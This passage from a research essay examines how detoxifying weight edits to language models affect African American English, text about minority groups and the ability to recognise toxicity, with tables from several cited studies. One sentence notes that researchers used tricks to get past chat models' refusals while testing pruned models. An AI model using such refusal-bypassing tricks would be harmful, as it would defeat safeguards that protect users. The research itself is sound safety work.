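Suppose an edit raises the loss on African American English from 5.53 to 5.83 and on the matched text from 4.77 to 4.87. The loss on the dialect rises by 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 more than the loss on the matched text, so its perplexity rises by a further 22%. The comparison uses increases in loss because the dialect was already harder for the model to predict before the edit. Researchers should also total the loss over whole words, since a model may split dialect spellings into more tokens.

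Several controls would make the result easier to interpret:

- Informal standard English would show whether the edit harms dialect in particular or casual language in general.
- Random task vectors or random directions of the same size would show how much of the damage any edit causes.
- A DPO model with the same toxicity score would show whether preference tuning does better.
- Several values of λ or of the number of deleted directions would show whether the extra damage grows with strength, as it did with GeDi.

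For projection, another check takes even less computation. Researchers could estimate a dialect direction d from harmless pairs and calculate ‖Pd‖, the length of the component of d in the toxic subspace. As with the DPO gradient, chance alone would give about 0.04 in GPT-2 medium, so a much larger value would be a warning sign.

Loss alone isn't enough to tell whether the edit removes language about minorities, because a model can avoid a subject almost completely without its loss rising much. Welbl and colleagues proved this for filters that reject some of a model's outputs. If ε is the smallest chance that the filter accepts a text and n is the text's length in tokens, filtering raises the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n. For example, if a filter accepted texts about female actors only once in 100 million tries, the loss on texts of 100 tokens would rise by at most 0.18 per token, or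 20% in perplexity, although the model would almost never produce such a text.

The bound doesn't apply directly to weight edits, but the test should still include generation. Researchers could give the original and edited models harmless openings, count how often each keeps to the dialect or continues to discuss the group, and ask dialect speakers to rate the results. They should compare the edited model with the original, since current models already drift towards standard English.

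### Would a reference adapter help?

Methods that separate the components two adapters share could in principle preserve dialect and language about minorities. Researchers would train one adapter on toxic comments and another on harmless text in African American English or about minority groups, then subtract only the part of the toxic adapter that the harmless one doesn't share. Nobody seems to have tried this.

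The proportions would matter. Suppose the toxic adapter's change is (6, 2), where the first number is abuse and the second is dialect.

| Reference adapter | Toxic minus reference | Toxic with its part along the reference removed |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| (0, 5) | (6, −3) | (6, 0) |

A reference made entirely of dialect text might produce the second row. Plain subtraction would then overcorrect, because negating (6, −3) pushes the model towards writing in dialect whether or not the user does. Removing the toxic adapter's component along the reference avoids this, because the result depends only on the reference's direction, not its length.

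The existing references could make the problem worse. Gao and colleagues used only comments with a toxicity score of zero, which excluded any comment that even one rater objected to. If raters object to harmless dialect or to the word "gay" more often than to other text, the reference will contain too little of both, and the toxicity-specific component will contain more of both.

For projection, the simplest remedy is to pair sentences that are in the same dialect and mention the same group. Subtracting their states then largely cancels those features. In the earlier example with two numbers, the first pair's difference would be (4, 0) instead of (4, 2), and the leading direction would represent only abuse.

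Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, estimated which words cause toxicity by replacing one word of a sentence at a time and measuring how much a classifier's score changed. In their example, replacing "stupid" in an insult about a gender lowered the score by 0.87, compared with only 0.04 for replacing the gender. They fine-tuned models to avoid words with large effects, and the loss on text about protected groups rose less than in Welbl and colleagues' models.

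That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the method also removed less toxicity. For OPT, the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 fell from 24% to 12% on non-toxic prompts but stayed at 97% on toxic ones. The word scores could still help to choose better sentence pairs or a better bad-word list.

Some cases will remain difficult with any reference. Members of a group sometimes use a slur for themselves without hostility, so the same word can be abusive or friendly depending on the speaker. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no such identity and generally shouldn't produce these words, though they accept that some applications need them. A model that can no longer predict these words may also be worse at following conversations where people use them without hostility.

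## Can an edited model still recognise toxic language?

An edited model can probably still recognise toxic language, at least in part, but nobody seems to have tested this for negation or projection. The closest experiments changed the training data or edited the weights in other ways. Most suggest that a model can lose much of its tendency to write toxic text and still recognise it fairly well.

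### Why recognition matters

Language models that moderate website comments must be able to tell insults from jokes. A chatbot must recognise an invitation to join in abuse before it can decline. Explaining where a slur comes from requires knowledge of the word and why it hurts. The self-check that did about as well as GloSS also depends on recognition, because the model has to detect toxicity in its own output. If an edit weakened that ability, combining the self-check with the edit would work less well than expected.

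Producing toxic text and recognising it are overlapping abilities, but a model can have one without the other. Producing it means giving it a high probability, while recognising it means having internal states that differ between toxic and harmless text in a way the model can use. For example, a model might almost never write an insult and still predict that a moderator's warning will follow one.

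### What the training data does to each ability

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured both abilities in models with 1.5 billion weights in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They removed from C4 the pages that Perspective API scored above a threshold, trained a new model on the rest, and then fine-tuned it to classify toxic text on several datasets. The table gives average changes relative to the model trained on all of C4, and the scores on two of the tests.

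| Training pages | Share kept | Toxic output | Recognition | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic removed | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | 91.4 | 85.7 |
| All | 100% | – | – | 91.1 | 84.2 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | 90.5 | 82.8 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | 90.5 | 81.9 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | 90.2 | 75.6 |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but reduced recognition by only about 5%. Most of that loss came from DynaHate, which contains examples that people wrote to fool classifiers. Having less training data probably doesn't explain the loss, because a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 improved recognition. However, fine-tuning before the test may have restored some of the lost recognition, so the gap between the models could have been larger without it.

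A model can also learn to recognise toxic text without learning to write it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued training OLMo 1B on about four billion tokens, 5% of them from toxic Reddit documents. In one version of their method, SLUNG, they kept the toxic words in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The model still had to predict the harmless words that followed, which is easier if it recognises the abuse.

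The SLUNG paper tested recognition by training linear probes on the model's final states to classify Civil Comments by toxicity. SLUNG models did better than a model trained normally on the same Reddit documents, and they wrote much less toxic text. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition, so the gain came from exposure to the toxic ones.

### Does more toxic training data make a model easier to detoxify?

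In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of filtering it out. They trained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum, up to 25% of the data. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at answering yes-or-no questions about whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic.

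They also trained a probe on each attention head to detect toxicity. The probes' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the one trained on none, but more of that model's heads had unusually accurate probes.

Next they steered the models away from toxicity by shifting the outputs of 30 attention heads during generation. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 and the loss on ordinary web text, which measures damage to the models.

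| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the C4 model before steering, but far less toxic on ToxiGen afterwards, at a similar loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, its advantage was small and disappeared with stronger steering. The difference was clearer with DPO, where the C4 model scored 29.7 and the 4chan model scored 13.0.

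Li and colleagues attribute this to how much the toxic direction overlaps with other features' directions. They measure a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. In a tiny transformer trained on artificial sequences, a rare feature became less entangled as it appeared more often in the data.

The same idea applies to projection. If the toxic direction has a cosine of 0.9 with a harmless feature, deleting the direction leaves 44% of that feature's length. With a cosine of 0.5, it leaves 87%. An edit should therefore do less unintended damage in a model trained on plenty of toxic text, but Li and colleagues didn't test weight edits.

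### The closest tests on edited models

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant weight edit. The researchers looked for weights that help chat models comply with harmful requests, including requests for hate speech and malware. To estimate how setting a weight to zero would change the loss on a harmful reply, they multiplied the weight by the gradient of that loss. They then set the most important weights to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed at most 0.001% of the weights, or about 80,000 in an eight-billion-weight model.

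The edited models complied with far fewer harmful requests, even when Orgad and colleagues used tricks to get past the models' refusals. The models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain why a request was harmful. At first they often refused these tasks too, but when the researchers wrote the start of the answer for them, their answers showed that most of the ability remained.

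This is encouraging for weight editing, but it may not carry over to the models in most detoxification experiments. Harmful output was much easier to separate from general ability in models trained to refuse harmful requests than in models with only basic pretraining, such as GPT-2 and the original Mistral-7B. Complying with a request for malware is also quite different from tending to continue a rude sentence with an insult.

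Preference tuning with DPO gives a less reassuring result, even though it leaves the toxic value vectors in place. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used DPO on Gemma-3-1B and then tested how well probes could detect the model's own toxic replies. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

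| How they chose the preference pairs | Toxic replies | AUROC, earlier probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

After training on pairs chosen by a classifier, the usual method, toxicity became noticeably harder to detect inside the model. But there was only one run per method, and probes retrained on the new model did worse than old ones. This suggests a lot of noise, because with enough examples a retrained probe should do at least as well. Only 11% of replies were toxic, down from 23% before training, so the retrained probes may have had too few toxic examples to learn from.

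Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, checked for knowledge more directly. They changed a Gemma chat model's activations, rather than its weights, to steer it away from toxicity, then asked it about the history of swear words and why slurs cause harm. They read its answers and judged them similar to the original model's, except that it censored or garbled some of the offensive words.

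### What each edit should spare

Projection cannot affect the states below the first edited layer. If ProFS edits layers 15 to 24 of GPT-2 medium, the first 14 layers compute the same numbers as before for the same text, so a probe on those layers must give the same result.

In the higher layers, some of the toxic signal should remain, because the edit removes only what the feed-forward blocks add. The numbers in this made-up example are contributions to the final state along one toxic direction.

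| Source | Toxic text | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and lower layers | 3 | 0 |
| Upper attention | 2 | 1 |
| Upper feed-forward blocks | 5 | 1 |
| Total before the edit | 10 | 2 |
| Total after the edit | 5 | 1 |

A probe trained before the edit might place its cut-off at 6, halfway between 10 and 2. After the edit it would miss the toxic text, which now scores 5. A retrained probe could move the cut-off to 3 and separate the two texts again. (In a real model, the upper attention layers would also respond to the edit, so their contributions would change.)

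Deleting the direction from the final state itself would give both texts a score of 0. A classifier trained before the edit would then fail, as one did in the BERT experiment by Wang, Sudhakar and Ji. But a classifier retrained after the edit might still separate the texts along other directions.

ProFS also leaves each block's keys unchanged, so the blocks can still respond to abuse in the text, but they can no longer write along the toxic directions. Answers like "yes" and "no" probably depend little on those directions, so the model should still be able to classify a text. The edit should impair quoting a slur or explaining its origin more, because the model has to write the word.

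Negating a task vector doesn't guarantee that the model can still recognise toxic language. Subtracting a full task vector can change every layer, including the embeddings and the MLP keys that activate on abusive text. Toxic fine-tuning may also teach the model to understand abusive text better, and subtracting the vector would then undo some of that understanding. The damage should grow with λ. Subtracting a LoRA adapter applied only to attention leaves the MLP keys unchanged but still changes their inputs, starting from the first layer.

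A third kind of edit, used in *Whispering Experts* (2024), weakens neurons more the better they detect toxic text. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half its output, and a perfect detector keeps none. The edit reduces toxic output, so the neurons that detect toxicity seem to help produce it too. That makes it less likely that an edit can remove one ability and leave the other intact.

### Why probes and prompts can disagree

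A linear probe shows whether a model's states contain information about toxicity, but not whether the model uses it. If an edit halves a neuron's output, a retrained probe can compensate by doubling its weight on that neuron. The rest of the model is not retrained, so the model's answers could get worse while the probe's accuracy stays the same.

Prompted classification means asking the model whether a text is toxic and comparing its scores for the possible answers. This tests whether the model can use its information about toxicity, but it might also answer wrongly because it refuses, as the pruned chat models did, or because it can't interpret the question. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021) found that the largest GPT-2 and T5 models were best at this. GPT-2 medium may already be so poor at it that an edit could hardly make it worse.

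Whether an edited model recognises toxic language also depends on how the task is worded. Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, studied a method that compares how probable a text is after a toxic prompt and after a harmless one, rather than asking the model for a label. Suppose an insult has a log-probability of −20 after the words "a rude comment" and −24 after "a polite comment", so the model classifies it as rude. If an edit lowers these to −26 and −25, the model classifies it as polite. The method relies on the model's ability to produce toxic text, so negation and projection could both break it without affecting the model's internal representation of toxicity.

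### A test of recognition

Ilharco et al., Hu et al. and the main ProFS and GloSS experiments measured toxicity only in the text that edited models generated. A direct test of recognition would need little new equipment. Mistral-7B is a good choice because ProFS and DPO results for it are already published, and the test should include a chat version that can follow the prompts.

They would make four edited versions of each model, using ProFS, full negation, a negated LoRA adapter and DPO. They would adjust the strength of the last three until all four had about the same toxicity on the challenge subset, then compare them with the original. Otherwise, the weakest edit might appear to preserve recognition best just because it changed the model least.

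The test texts should come from ToxiGen and DynaHate, since toxic copies of a model are usually trained on Civil Comments. Half the texts should be toxic, because a classifier that labels every comment harmless is 90% accurate on a collection where only one comment in ten is toxic. For this reason, the accuracy of over 91% that Yang and colleagues report for their probes on Jigsaw's comments is hard to interpret. Researchers should also include harmless texts that contain swear words, to check that the model recognises more than vocabulary.

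For each model, they would measure:

- the AUROC of probes at every layer, both those trained before the edit and those retrained after it
- accuracy on yes-or-no questions with a few worked examples, comparing the scores for the two answers and counting refusals separately
- accuracy when the model compares the text's probability after a toxic and a harmless prompt
- the quality of answers to questions about slurs, as rated by people who don't know which model wrote them

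Random edits of the same size would serve as a control, as in the proposed dialect test. With 2,000 texts and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points, so the test could reliably detect a loss of about four points, roughly the loss that the strictest filter caused in Longpre and colleagues' model.

If the edited model's yes-or-no answers got worse but retrained probes did as well as before, the model would still contain the information about toxicity, and a moderation system could read it with a probe. If the retrained probes also did worse in the upper layers, the edit would have removed some of that information there. A probe on the unedited lower layers would still work under ProFS, but negation might leave no unedited layer to probe.
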